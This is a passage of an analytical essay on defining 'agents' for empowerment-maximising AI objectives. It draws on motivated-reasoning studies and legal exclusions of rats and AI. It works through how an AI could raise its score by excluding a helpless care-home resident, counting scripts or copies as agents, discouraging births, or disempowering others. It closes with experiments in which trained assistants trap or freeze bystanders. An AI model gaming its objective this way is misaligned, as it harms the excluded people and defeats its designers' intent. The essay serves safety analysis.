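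Two laboratories could agree on that result, but the classification still leaves some room for interpretation. The modified memristor changes its rule according to a further rule, which is fixed. If an inspector treats the adjustable sensitivity as one more item in the device's memory, the whole device follows a single fixed rule and falls into Class II, which is Zadeh's problem again. The paper's own examples show how much can depend on description. It puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. And because Class III is only a necessary condition for agency, people can use it to exclude a being but can't use it alone to show that a being is an agent.

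López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also want an account that experiments can refute. They say that if an observer only has to identify some preferred state to call a system an agent, the concept no longer separates the system's own norms from purposes that a user gives it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20° because somebody set the dial, whereas a cell keeps its chemistry within limits because it would otherwise fall apart, and its own processes continually rebuild the parts that maintain those limits. On the biological route they describe, agency begins when a self-maintaining system like the cell also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its environment accordingly.

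The octopus fits this account well, while a chatbot that does nothing to maintain its own hardware would probably fit it poorly. The information-processing account disregards by design what a system is made of, and it lists some artificial neural networks in Class III. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) distinguishes four levels of agency, concedes that researchers disagree over which level deserves the name, and emphasizes whether the agent itself initiates its actions. Each of these accounts may place agency in the system, but an interested party can still choose among them. For example, a company that wanted its chatbot excluded would cite López-Díaz and Gershenson.

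### Fixing the frame in advance

If some choice is unavoidable, people can still make it in public and before they know whom it will affect. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A driver isn't moving relative to the truck beside her, but the police can ticket her for speeding because everybody knows in advance that they measure speed relative to the road. Similarly, the mouse's result depends on which question people choose, but once they have chosen the cheese test, the living mouse scores 0.53 bits whoever runs it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the practical use of such measures, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they fit.

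A public frame for the aquarium might place every animal's boundary at its skin, require the causal diagram to include the location of food, and list the goals that inspectors must test. The owner could still lobby for a frame that suits him, but he would have to do it openly and accept the same frame for every animal. This makes abuse easier to see, though it doesn't guarantee that the published frame is a good one.

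Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Suppose the crabs are moved to the tank on the other side. If the dimming of the lights explains what the octopus does, the octopus will open the same lid as before. If it wants crabs, it will probably follow them. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) applies the same standard to a language model. In the court case *Mata*, lawyers assumed that a system that "knew" legal citations would not invent them, but it did. Treating the system as a producer of likely text would have predicted this better than treating it as committed to the truth.

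Dennett sometimes defined an agent as anything we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and goals to it, which seems to make agency depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as its definition. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity doesn't depend on their explanations. Similarly, if "it wants crabs" best explains what the octopus does, that is evidence that the octopus really is an agent and would remain one even if the owner stopped listening.

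But the best predictor depends on what is being predicted. The owner's frame of tank, pump and heater predicts the electricity bill very well. A defender of a rule about empowerment could answer that the relevant predictions are about what a being would do with more options, and the tank frame is little help with those. A harder problem is that predictive success also depends on the predictor. People explain one another by beliefs and desires partly because they cannot follow every neuron. An AI with a sufficiently detailed model of the brain might predict people better without mentioning anything they want. On Dennett's definition, people might then stop being agents for that AI. List can reply that their agency doesn't depend on the AI's needs, and that an explanation by goals may still be simpler and more informative. But an AI that looked for agents by asking which systems it needed to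 explain by their goals could miss people.

### A confused picture of what people want

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes draws the more radical conclusion that our everyday idea of empowerment relies on a false picture of free will, in which an uncaused self wants things and acts on its wants. On this picture, a person is manipulated when someone else's will is the true origin of what she does. But every desire has causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversation. Byrnes argues that the better an observer can model a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether she is expressing her own agency.

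Byrnes mainly worries that people's goals are partly unsettled and easy to change, and that nobody has found a principled way to tell good ways of changing them from bad ones. Whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether we like it. Byrnes considers several proposed definitions. One compares what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but telling her a plain fact can also change what she wants. Another recognises an agent by its results being easier to predict than its methods. But a man whom an AI has brainwashed into loving paperclips, and who then carries out an ingenious plan to make more of them, easily passes that test.

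Cannell, whose essay proposed empowering others without first learning their goals, mentions this problem and expects that powerful AI systems will have to solve it anyway. Byrnes doubts that a solution for the AI would also work for humans. An AI that wants paperclips has an obvious reason to keep wanting them, whereas people are still working out what they want.

List's view of free will doesn't separate counsel from manipulation. For him, a free agent acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives, and would have acted differently with a different intention. This view requires no uncaused self and is a coherent alternative to the picture that Byrnes attacks, but the brainwashed man meets all three conditions.

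A commenter on Byrnes's post thinks that a natural definition of non-manipulation probably exists. The commenter argues that a general problem-solver has to divide its work into smaller problems, and that it would make no progress if the part working on one problem kept overwriting the goals of the other parts. Any powerful mind must therefore have found some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. The commenter admits that this argument doesn't show how such a mind does it, and Byrnes replies that human minds don't consist of separate parts in that sense.

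The formulas for empowerment are less confused than the everyday idea because they don't refer to free will, but they don't solve the problem. If an AI persuades the woman in the hall to want only the second of her four doors, her channel capacity is still 2 bits, so her measured empowerment doesn't fall.

This weakness affects a rule about humans as much as a rule about agents, so it gives no reason to prefer either. It does show that someone can abuse an empowerment rule without controlling who counts. If they can't remove a person from the list, they can still change what that person wants.

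### When moving the dispute is harmless

Replacing "human" with "agent" is harmless only if the new definition is harder to bend than the old one, or if people can detect its abuse more easily. Otherwise everyone gives up a familiar word, with laws and habits built around it, for one that is just as easy to abuse.

Slack here means the number of frames that predict a being's behaviour reasonably well and still exclude it, not the number a philosopher can imagine, which will always be large. For a healthy adult there are hardly any such frames, but a strict rule about human descent leaves just as little slack, so she gains little from the change from "human" to "agent". A newborn may even lose by it, because the descent rule protects newborns more reliably. The word "human" excludes the octopus with no slack, whereas under "agent" the owner at least has to defend a diagram with no crabs in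 it.

A critic can detect that someone has bent the definition of agency only if the definition is specific enough to check. "Pursues goals in a meaningful way" is too vague. If the variables, candidate goals and tests are published, she can add a missing goal and repeat the calculation.

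## Do people bend such definitions in their own favour?

The aquarium owner who left the crabs out of his diagram is fictional, but supporters of the wide rule and their critics both assume that real people would behave as he does. Psychologists have tested this assumption in related settings by asking people to judge job candidates, rate the minds of animals, and choose whether to learn whom their decisions affect. None of these experiments was about agency, and researchers failed to reproduce one of the best-known results.

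### Redefining what a job requires

In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess candidates for the job of police chief. Some candidates were streetwise and others had more formal education, and the researchers varied which of the two was a man. The evaluators changed their idea of what the job required rather than misjudging anyone's strengths. They thought education mattered more for a police chief when the man was the educated candidate than when he was the streetwise one. The bias disappeared in a later experiment in the series, in which evaluators had to commit to their criteria before they learned a candidate's gender.

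This closely resembles rewriting a criterion of agency after seeing whom it would admit. An evaluator can do this without lying about any candidate, and may not notice doing it. The people who shifted the criteria in favour of men considered themselves more objective than the others did. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) had already described similar behaviour in six studies, in which people who chose by social group justified the choice with more acceptable criteria.

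But the 2005 experiments used small samples. In 2020 Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reported a larger study in *Creative destruction in science*, which combined materials from the first experiment and a 2007 follow-up. This time male evaluators slightly preferred the women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had almost no preference. Overall, a candidate's gender had no effect on the criteria. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against women.

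Tierney and colleagues think that participants may have learned to recognise such studies. Those who had taken part in similar ones before were more likely to favour women, perhaps because they were afraid of looking sexist. Attitudes may also have changed in fifteen years. Evaluators who rated themselves as highly objective chose criteria that suited the female candidates, which does fit the original theory in one way. Perhaps some people still choose criteria to suit the candidate they prefer, and now prefer the woman. But this is one subgroup in a study that tested many effects, so I wouldn't draw a general conclusion from it.

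The replication did not include the commitment experiment. The closest later test is a 2019 study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Parents and people who planned to have children read about research comparing day care with care at home. Some of them first had to say which research method they trusted more, random assignment or statistical matching. The others tended to reject whichever method's results contradicted what they already believed, but those who had chosen a method beforehand showed no such tendency.

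Ebersole's study supports early commitment, but doesn't show that it reduces self-interested judgement. Some of the parents in the study used day care, or expected to, although they believed that home care was better for children. They therefore had good reason to hope that the research would favour day care. In an earlier experiment, such people had judged the methods by their hopes, but here they judged them by their beliefs, so there was no wishful thinking for commitment to remove. This suggests that, under a rule about agency, an inspector who has always thought of octopuses as simple creatures may be as much of a problem as one whom the owner has bribed, and that choosing the test in advance might restrain the first inspector too.

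### Rating the mind of tonight's dinner

Research on animals is closer to the subject, because people who eat meat have an obvious stake in what a cow can think and feel. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies with Australian students. In the first, 71 students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, fear, memory and planning, and said whether they would eat each one. The researchers excluded eight vegetarians and found that people attributed less mind to the animals they were more willing to eat. The correlation was −0.42, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect inverse one.

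That correlation is weak evidence about motives. People may deny minds to the animals they eat, or they may prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, and a prawn probably does have a simpler mind than a gorilla. The second study therefore kept the kind of animal constant. Sixty-six meat-eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep in a field. They read in the captions that one animal would move to other paddocks and eat grass, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on average and those of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.08.

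In the third study, 128 students first rated either a cow or a sheep, in what they took to be a separate pilot study. After an unrelated task, they learned that the main study might require them to eat meat. Anyone who objected could do another task instead, and eight people dropped out. The rest wrote an essay on how meat gets from the farm to the shop, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in front of them. Half of them expected to taste the meat, and the other half expected to taste an apple. While the experimenter fetched plates, they rated the other animal, which for the meat group was the one they were about to eat. The apple group's average rating hardly changed, from 4.40 to 4.38, but the meat group's fell from 4.31 to 4.03.

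This is the best evidence that having an interest in the answer changes people's judgement. Both groups had thought about slaughter, but only the group expecting to eat meat lowered its ratings of animals' minds. People whose ratings fell further also felt slightly less bad afterwards, which fits the theory that denying animals' minds eases the discomfort of eating them.

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters and published their plan in advance. The correlation was −0.45, almost the same as before. The slaughter caption again lowered the ratings, from 4.81 to 4.66, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.40 in the original. In both the original and the replication, participants rated the grazing animal first and the one bound for slaughter second,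 so answering the same questions twice might explain some of the drop. The apple group makes this less likely, since its members also rated two animals in turn.

Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the roast meat study, so the most direct evidence still comes from 120 students. They also mention a study by Possidónio and colleagues that used mostly mammals and birds and found no link between an animal's perceived mind and its edibility. The shifts are small, too. A fall of 0.15 points on a seven-point scale could change how someone classifies an animal only if the animal was already close to the line.

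### Choosing not to find out

A person can also avoid the evidence without changing the criterion or the ratings. Kuang, Dana and Weber studied this with a simple game in their 2007 paper *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. One player chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. In one version of the game, another player gets $1 if she chooses A and $5 if she chooses B. In the other version, the other player's payoffs are swapped, so A is better for both of them. She doesn't know which version she is playing, but she can find out for free by clicking a button.

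*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the players chose without clicking. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. Grossman and Hua also combined 14 later studies, in which 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a larger meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40% stayed ignorant and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everybody received it.

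The finding is therefore much more secure than the one about police chiefs, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. Inattention explains part of it, since fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when the game revealed the payoffs unless they declined. But inattention can't explain why people readily click the button once ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish. Observers may also accept the excuse, blaming a person less for harm she didn't know about.

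The aquarium owner could use the same excuse by never filming the octopus at night. He could then accept any definition of agency and truthfully say that he has seen no sign of it. A company that never tests its AI system for goals could say the same. The comparison has limits, because the players avoided learning about a financial consequence for someone they knew was human, whereas the owner would be avoiding evidence about whether there is anybody to harm. A 2025 study of whether meat-eaters avoid information about the harms of meat comes closer to his situation, and Grossman and Hua describe its results as mixed.

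### Rats that are not animals

Experiments measure small shifts in private judgements, but a single clause in a law can exclude millions of creatures. The clearest case is the US Animal Welfare Act, the main federal law on the treatment of animals in laboratories. The original 1966 act covered dogs, cats, primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. In 1970 Congress extended it to other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture determined were used in research. The Department of Agriculture then used this discretion to leave out rats, mice and birds.

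Animal protection groups challenged the exclusion in court. A federal judge ruled against the department in 1992, but an appeals court set the ruling aside two years later because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. In 2000 the department settled another lawsuit by agreeing to begin work on rules for the excluded animals. Groups representing biomedical research, including the National Association for Biomedical Research, opposed the change. In 2002 Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina amended that year's farm bill to move the exclusion from the department's regulations into the act itself. Since then the act's definition of "animal" has not covered birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* or mice of the genus *Mus* if they were bred for research.

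The number of animals affected is uncertain, because laboratories don't have to report animals that the law doesn't count. The department records roughly 800,000 animals a year from the species it does count. In 2021 the veterinarian Larry Carbone extrapolated from the records of a group of large institutions and estimated that American laboratories use about 111 million rats and mice a year. Research organisations consider this far too high, but even a tenth of his estimate would be many times the number of animals the act protects.

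The exclusion has a defence that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Institutions that receive money from the US Public Health Service must already follow its policy on laboratory animals, which covers all vertebrates, so a second set of inspections would cost a lot and might add little. This defence doesn't apply to a private company that works only with mice and takes no federal money, because such a company can escape both systems.

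The exclusion also doesn't depend on any trait of the animals. A wild rat that a researcher catches in an alley is an "animal" under the act, while a rat from a laboratory breeder is not, even if the two would behave identically in every test. Avoiding duplicate paperwork may be a good reason to exempt the bred rat from some rules, but it isn't a reason to think that rat has less of whatever makes the wild one worth protecting. The groups that sought the exclusion also saved money by it, so this case fits the definition of gaming better than any of the experiments do. But nobody hid anything or claimed that mice lack minds. Congress changed the definition in public, and the change has stood for more than twenty years.

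Legislators don't always define such terms to suit commercial interests. Britain extended its law on animal sentience to octopuses, crabs and lobsters in 2022, after a review of the scientific evidence, although the people who catch and sell these animals had an interest in keeping them out.

### Laws about what AI can never be

Several American states have excluded AI from legal personhood before anyone has made a serious claim on an AI's behalf. A 2022 law in Idaho denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota wrote a similar exclusion into its definition of "person" in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

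These laws are largely a response to the movement for the rights of nature, which has persuaded courts and parliaments in some countries to recognise rivers as legal persons. In Utah, campaigners had called for legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. If the lake had rights, lawyers could sue the farms and towns that take its water on its behalf. The people who use the water therefore benefit from the law, but that doesn't show that they asked for it or that legislators passed it for their sake. Someone could also oppose personhood for lakes because they think elected officials should decide how to share out water.

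The bill that Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in September 2025 covers only AI and goes further. It declares AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and denies them legal personhood. It also bars them from marrying, owning property and serving as company officers. Claggett says he wants a human to be liable when an AI system causes harm.

That is a strong independent defence, and it works against some powerful interests. If an AI system could be a legal person, its maker might argue that the system alone was to blame for an accident, which would help the maker avoid paying damages and leave victims with a claim against a system that had no money. Refusing to recognise the system as a person protects the public by keeping the maker responsible. The same refusal also suits the industry, because it lets companies go on owning, copying and deleting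 their systems whatever those systems turn out to be like.

The two halves of the Ohio bill, on legal personhood and on sentience, differ in kind. Legislators create legal personhood and may grant or refuse it for practical reasons. Corporations have it in all of these states, though nobody thinks they feel pain. Whether a system is sentient is a question of fact, which a vote can't change. A bill that only assigned liability to owners and developers would achieve Claggett's stated aim without ruling on sentience. Declaring all AI systems nonsentient decides the question in advance for systems that don't exist yet, and gives courts a reason to disregard any evidence that researchers later find. This doesn't prove a selfish motive, since many people sincerely believe that no machine could ever be sentient.

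### From merit and minds to agency

None of these cases involves a dispute over who is an agent. The police-chief experiments concern merit, the Animal Welfare Act concerns legal protection, and a person can believe that a rat pursues goals and still vote to exclude it from that protection. The cases show that people with a stake in a definition sometimes get it changed, which supports a general suspicion of those who do the classifying. They don't show whether "agent" is easier or harder to bend than "human", because no experiment has compared the two words.

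The closest evidence comes from the studies of meat. In their third study, Bastian and colleagues used a scale that covered pain and hunger as well as choosing, planning, intending and reasoning, which many definitions of agency require. But they averaged all 18 items, so we can't tell from their result which ratings fell. If people mainly denied that the cow could suffer, a rule based on agency might be harder to bend than one based on sentience, because people who eat meat have little reason to deny that a cow can find its way to a gate. That might change if the law protected whatever could plan. People now have a motive to doubt that animals suffer because the suffering makes them feel guilty, and under such a law they would have a similar motive to doubt that cows plan.

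Behaviour is at least easier to observe than pain. Anyone can watch a film of an octopus opening a lid, and someone who wants to deny that it is an agent will find it easier to dispute what the film means than what it shows. Similarly, people in the original police-chief experiments accepted the facts about the candidates but changed the standard for judging them. The failed replication makes this a weak precedent, but formal measures of goal-directedness also suggest that the choice of test leaves more room for abuse than the calculation does.

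Much of this psychology also depends on conscience. Bastian and colleagues favour the theory that people see less of a mind in the cow because they dislike hurting creatures with minds but want to enjoy their dinner. A company has no such discomfort to relieve, and we have no reason to assume that an AI system does. Either might still redraw a boundary for its own gain, as the opponents of the rules on rats and mice did, but experiments on people who feel guilty about eating meat can't predict how often that would happen.

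## How could an AI that maximises empowerment gain by deciding who counts?

An AI that maximises empowerment could gain by excluding someone, even if it has no conscience to ease, because its score depends on who is counted. Whether it gains depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that combines individuals' empowerment into one total. Some rules raise the score when people are dropped, and others when people are added. The rule that most favours the weak also raises the score most when they are left out.

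### From one person's goals to everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham build their objective in four steps.

1. Capability, C, is the chance that a person attains one particular goal, with the discount for delay.
2. Individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have. Eight goals that she can attain for certain give her 3 bits, and a single one gives her 0.
3. Present aggregate power, P, combines the individual power of everyone in the counted set.
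4. Long-term power, L, combines P over all future moments, and marks down futures in which power is uneven or uncertain. The AI favours actions that lead to a high L.

The counted set enters at the third step:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The symbol Σ means that the AI adds up the terms 2^(−ξI) from the frozen embryo example, one for each person. A higher ξ favours the weak more strongly. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits contributes 1, a person with 1 bit contributes ½, and a person with 3 bits contributes ⅛. The sum therefore measures weakness. The logarithm turns it back into bits, and the minus sign makes P rise as weakness falls. For one person, with ξ = 1, P is her own power.

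Suppose an AI runs a small care home with three residents. Two are healthy and have 3 bits of power each. The third has had a stroke and cannot move or speak, so she has 0 bits. The three terms are ⅛, ⅛ and 1, which sum to 1.25, so P = −log₂ 1.25 = −0.32. If the AI gives one more bit to a healthy resident, P rises by 0.07. If it gives that bit to the third resident instead, P rises by 0.74, about ten times as much.

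Heitzig and Potham deliberately emphasise the weak, and in their 2025 version they set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If somebody falls from 1 bit to 0, her term grows by ½. If a second person also starts with 1 bit, his term shrinks by less than ½ however powerful he becomes, so his gain can't make up for her loss. A higher ξ gives more protection, and with ξ = 3 even seven such people couldn't gain enough to make up for her loss.

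### The reward for dropping the weakest

The AI could buy the third resident a device that follows her eye movements and lets her write, call a nurse and control her room. If the device brings her up to 3 bits, the sum falls to three eighths and P rises to 1.42. If the AI instead buys nothing and stops counting her, the sum falls to two eighths and P rises to 2.00. She still can't call a nurse, but the AI's score is higher than if she had become as capable as the other two.

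A better device would not change this. As her power grows, her term shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, so P rises towards 2.00. Heitzig and Potham wanted the most powerful people to have little influence on the total, so in their formula a resident with unlimited power adds nothing to that total, exactly like a resident who isn't in the sum. They raise the question of who counts as human but take the set of humans as given, and they do not consider an AI that removes somebody from it. The calculation about the third resident therefore extends their paper.

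How much the AI gains by excluding someone also depends on whom it excludes. If it dropped one of the healthy residents instead, P would rise only from −0.32 to −0.17. The third resident accounts for 80% of the sum, so helping her raises P a lot, and so does excluding her. If the AI dropped all three residents, the sum would be zero and P would be infinite. An AI could raise P by excluding helpless people, much as people can escape their discomfort at somebody's helplessness by dehumanising them.

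Exclusion becomes more attractive when the AI looks further ahead, because it takes effect at once while help takes time. Suppose the device takes a week to arrive and the AI looks two weeks ahead. With the simplest settings for the remaining parameters and no discount for the second week, helping her gives L = −log₂ (1.25 + 0.375) = −0.70, while dropping her gives L = −log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = 1.00. The advantage of exclusion grows from about 0.6 bits to 1.7. Heitzig and Potham also describe a version that first works out each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the results using the same kind of sum, so dropping somebody raises that total too.

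Excluding a person also removes the protection of their last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, which gives P = 0, and the AI could take everything from the first and raise the second to 5 bits. If both count, P would fall to −0.04, so the AI has a reason to leave the first person alone. If the first person no longer counts, the same action gives P = 5.

Heitzig and Potham's AI maximises "softly", so a better score makes an action more likely but not certain. A parameter β sets how much more likely. If the AI had to choose between the device and the exclusion using only P, exclusion would be 1.5 times as likely as the device with β = 1 and about 58 times as likely with β = 10. Heitzig and Potham say they use soft maximisation partly because errors in the model will make some actions seem empowering when they aren't. Dropping the third resident is one such action. A low β would make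 the AI less likely to drop her, but also less likely to buy her the device when exclusion isn't possible.

### Sums, averages and a break-even point

Other aggregation rules give different rewards. The table applies four of them to the care home, with ξ = 1 in the first row. In the last column, the AI still counts the third resident and also counts ten new agents with 1 bit each.

| | At the start | Third resident helped to 3 bits | Third resident dropped | Ten one-bit agents added |
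|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham's P | −0.32 | 1.42 | 2.00 | −2.64 |
| Sum | 6 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.23 |
| Lowest individual score | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An AI that maximises a plain sum gains nothing by dropping the third resident, because she contributes nothing to the total. It does gain by helping her, so it has a reason to keep counting her. But a bit for her adds no more to the sum than a bit for a healthy resident, and she may be the hardest to help. The greater danger is that the AI could add agents to the count. In the last column, adding ten one-bit agents raises the sum from 6 to 16, while the best the AI could do with the device was 9. If a chess program or a simple script counts as an agent, the AI can raise its score by writing scripts instead of looking after the residents. It could also count itself and its copies.

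An AI that maximises average empowerment gains by excluding anyone who is below the average of the others. In the care home, dropping the third resident produces the same average as giving her 3 bits, and it takes less effort. One exclusion can also lead to another. If three residents have 5, 3 and 1 bits, the average is 3. Dropping the weakest raises it to 4, and the resident with 3 bits is now the weakest. Dropping him raises it to 5, and only the most powerful resident is left. Maximising the lowest individual score instead has the same fault, because the AI can always remove whoever has that score.

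These differences come from each rule's break-even point, the amount of power at which it makes no difference to the AI whether a being counts. For the sum, it is 0 bits. For the average, it is the average of everyone else's power. For Heitzig and Potham's rule, it is infinite, so counting any real person lowers P.

A designer can move the break-even point but can't easily remove it. Under any rule where the total rises whenever a member's power rises, the total that includes the third resident grows with her power, while the total without her stays the same. The two totals can therefore be equal at no more than one level of her power. The AI gains by dropping her if her power is below that level and by counting her if it is above. This argument doesn't apply to the lowest-score rule, but only because that rule often ignores changes in a person's power, and the AI still gains under it by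 excluding the weakest person. So if the AI has any influence over the list, the formula alone can't make it indifferent to who is on it.

Whether an AI can raise the sum by excluding someone also depends on where the scale puts zero. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, a person with very little control can have negative power. Suppose each of the third resident's days ends in one of eight ways, all equally likely whatever she tries to do. With the parameter values Heitzig and Potham favour, her power is −3 bits. The sum for the care home is then 3 if she is counted and 6 if she is excluded.

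Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has long studied the same pattern in totals and averages of happiness. Heitzig and Potham expect its problems to arise for their objective too. An AI is a new case because the same system may apply the formula, influence who counts and act on the result.

An AI and the people around it may also have opposite incentives. The man who registered nine programs as agents wanted the AI to count them, because they increased his share. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, an AI would have a reason to reject them, because every weak program lowers P. Rejecting the programs happens to be right, but the AI would have the same reason to reject newborn babies, who would also lower P.

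### Changing the list and changing the world

An AI can reduce the number of agents it counts in two ways. It can change its model of who is an agent while everybody stays the same, or it can change the world so that somebody actually stops qualifying.

Heitzig and Potham's AI cannot change who counts by choosing an action, because the set of humans is an input to its calculations. Suppose a different AI can edit its own list and considers removing the third resident tonight. If it scores tomorrow's outcomes using tonight's list, the edit looks harmful, because tomorrow the AI will neglect somebody who counts. If it uses tomorrow's list instead, the edit looks like a gain of 2.32 bits. A designer can therefore avoid this incentive to edit by making the AI score future outcomes with its current list.

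But a model can also change without any decision to change it. Suppose engineers train two parts of an AI together, one that recognises agents and one that chooses actions, and reward both for a high P. Training strengthens whatever raises P, and overlooking the third resident raises it, so the first part may gradually become worse at recognising people like her. This can happen without anything in the AI representing it as cheating. Heitzig and Potham say that "convenient" inaccuracies might enter through the training of the AI's model of the world or the choice of how much detail it contains.

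The level of detail matters because a coarse model can merge people. Suppose the third resident is married to one of the healthy ones, and the AI's model treats the couple as a single household with the husband's 3 bits. The sum is again two eighths and P is again 2.00. The total now leaves out her needs, even though nobody has denied that she is a person.

The second way requires no error, because death removes a person from almost any list of living agents. If the AI drops the dead from its sum, the third resident's death raises P from −0.32 to 2.00, more than any medical treatment could. If it counts the dead at 0 bits, her death leaves the total unchanged, and the death of a healthy resident lowers P to −1.09. Heitzig and Potham's set of humans is fixed, which corresponds to keeping the dead in the sum. Their expectation that the AI will protect people from harm depends on this, since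 an AI that dropped the dead would have much less reason to prevent deaths.

A fixed set causes a problem when children are born. Suppose all three residents have 3 bits, so that P is 1.42, and the AI adds each newborn to the sum. A baby with 0 bits lowers P to −0.46. When she grows up and has 3 bits too, P is 1.00, which is still below 1.42. An AI with this objective would have a reason to discourage births even if every child went on to lead a full life. Cannell expects the danger that an AI will end reproduction to fade as the group it empowers becomes broader, but Heitzig and Potham's rule penalises each birth even when the group is the whole of humanity.

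The definition of agency can make matters worse if it refers to power. Besides the definition based on adapting to consequences, Cannell suggests a related one, in which agents are systems that maintain their potential power over the future. Under this definition the third resident may not be an agent, since she can't do anything. The AI would then start with two people and P = 2.00. If it took away all the power of one of them, he would stop being an agent too and P would rise to 3.00, so the objective would reward the AI for disempowering him completely.

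Every classification in that example is correct by the definition, so an audit of the classifier would find no mistakes. The same is true in the case of the assistant whose memory the company permanently wiped.

Identity over time causes a similar difficulty. Cannell notes that an AI has to find the same agent in each predicted future before it can calculate her empowerment there. He concludes that such an AI will try to preserve the agent's identity, which follows if failing to find her counts as a loss. But if the AI skips futures in which it can't find her, a stroke that changes her beyond recognition may not count as a loss.

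### Would a learned model see people as people do?

In practice, the AI would learn a model of the world from data instead of being given a complete handwritten list of agents, and the model would have to divide the world into agents and everything else. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner and Cannell disagreed about whether this division would match the one people make.

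Steiner pointed out that an AI could usefully describe the same human being in many ways. It could describe her as a mechanism that keeps its oxygen and water in balance, or as a collection of atoms that obey the laws of physics. It could also describe her as a vehicle for many small drives that each want something, while she as a whole wants nothing, or as an agent that includes her clothes and phone. What would empower her depends on which description the AI uses, because each implies a different actor with different possible actions. Steiner therefore thought that engineers couldn't train a model of the world first and add concern for humans later. The model itself would have to respond to how humans want others to see them.

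Cannell replied that he meant a different kind of AI, one that works much like a brain. He thought Steiner's descriptions came from language and science and had little to do with how brains represent other people. Humans felt empathy long before anybody had heard of atoms or economics, so a brain-like AI shouldn't need those ideas to recognise a person, or be misled by them.

Steiner partly changed his mind. He accepted that animals reliably evolve to recognise other minds, and that an AI trained in an environment like our ancestors' might learn to see people much as we do. But he thought that a different environment, or a training method that relies more on memorisation than evolution does, could produce a different sense of what a mind is. He also denied that the odd descriptions require language. Someone who says birds fly south to avoid winter has already attributed a human concept to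 the birds, though this feels like just observing them.

Steiner eventually thought that different AIs would probably agree more about what it means to empower an agent than about human values in general. His main worry was no longer that an AI would fail to find the right concept. Cannell conceded that an AI might have trouble learning an accurate model of human motives, and he took this as a further reason to build AI that resembles the brain. He also admitted that an AI devoted to empowerment might keep people alive and wealthy but care less about their suffering than they would like.

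The exchange is reassuring about ordinary adults, because most ways of modelling the world would probably pick them out. It is less reassuring about the third resident, who shows few of the signs that people or animals use to recognise a mind. Both writers also discuss mistakes about who counts that don't raise the AI's score. If an AI's score rises when it overlooks somebody, later training for a high score could change whom it counts, even if its first model agreed with ours.

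### What happens to people outside the count

Experiments have shown how an empowerment-maximising AI can affect someone its objective leaves out. In a set of test environments called Disempower-Grid, a simulated user and a bystander walk around a grid while an assistant moves boxes. The original version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examined four example grids in detail. The two simulated people were not competing, because both could stand on the target square at once and each received a separate reward.

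The researchers trained assistants on four measures of the user's freedom: an estimate of empowerment, how widely the user's final positions varied, how many positions the user could reach, and how unpredictable the final position was if the user moved at random. In all four grids, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment whichever measure it was trained on, so the result doesn't depend on one peculiar formula.

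In the first grid, the assistant freed the user from a corner by pushing a box into a hallway, where it trapped the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. The bystander's loss did not benefit the user and happened only because the objective did not penalise it.

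In the fourth grid, the assistant had no body, but it could move any box and freeze the bystander in place for four time steps. As training went on, it froze the bystander more often and the user's empowerment rose, though the researchers had never rewarded it for harming anyone. A being who isn't counted can still get in the way of those who are, so excluding her may expose her to interference as well as neglect.

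Yang and colleagues then made 110 variations of the first grid by moving the targets and the keys that each person had to collect before reaching them. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the target was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block the passage with the box. Giving the user and the bystander different targets did not prevent the harm.

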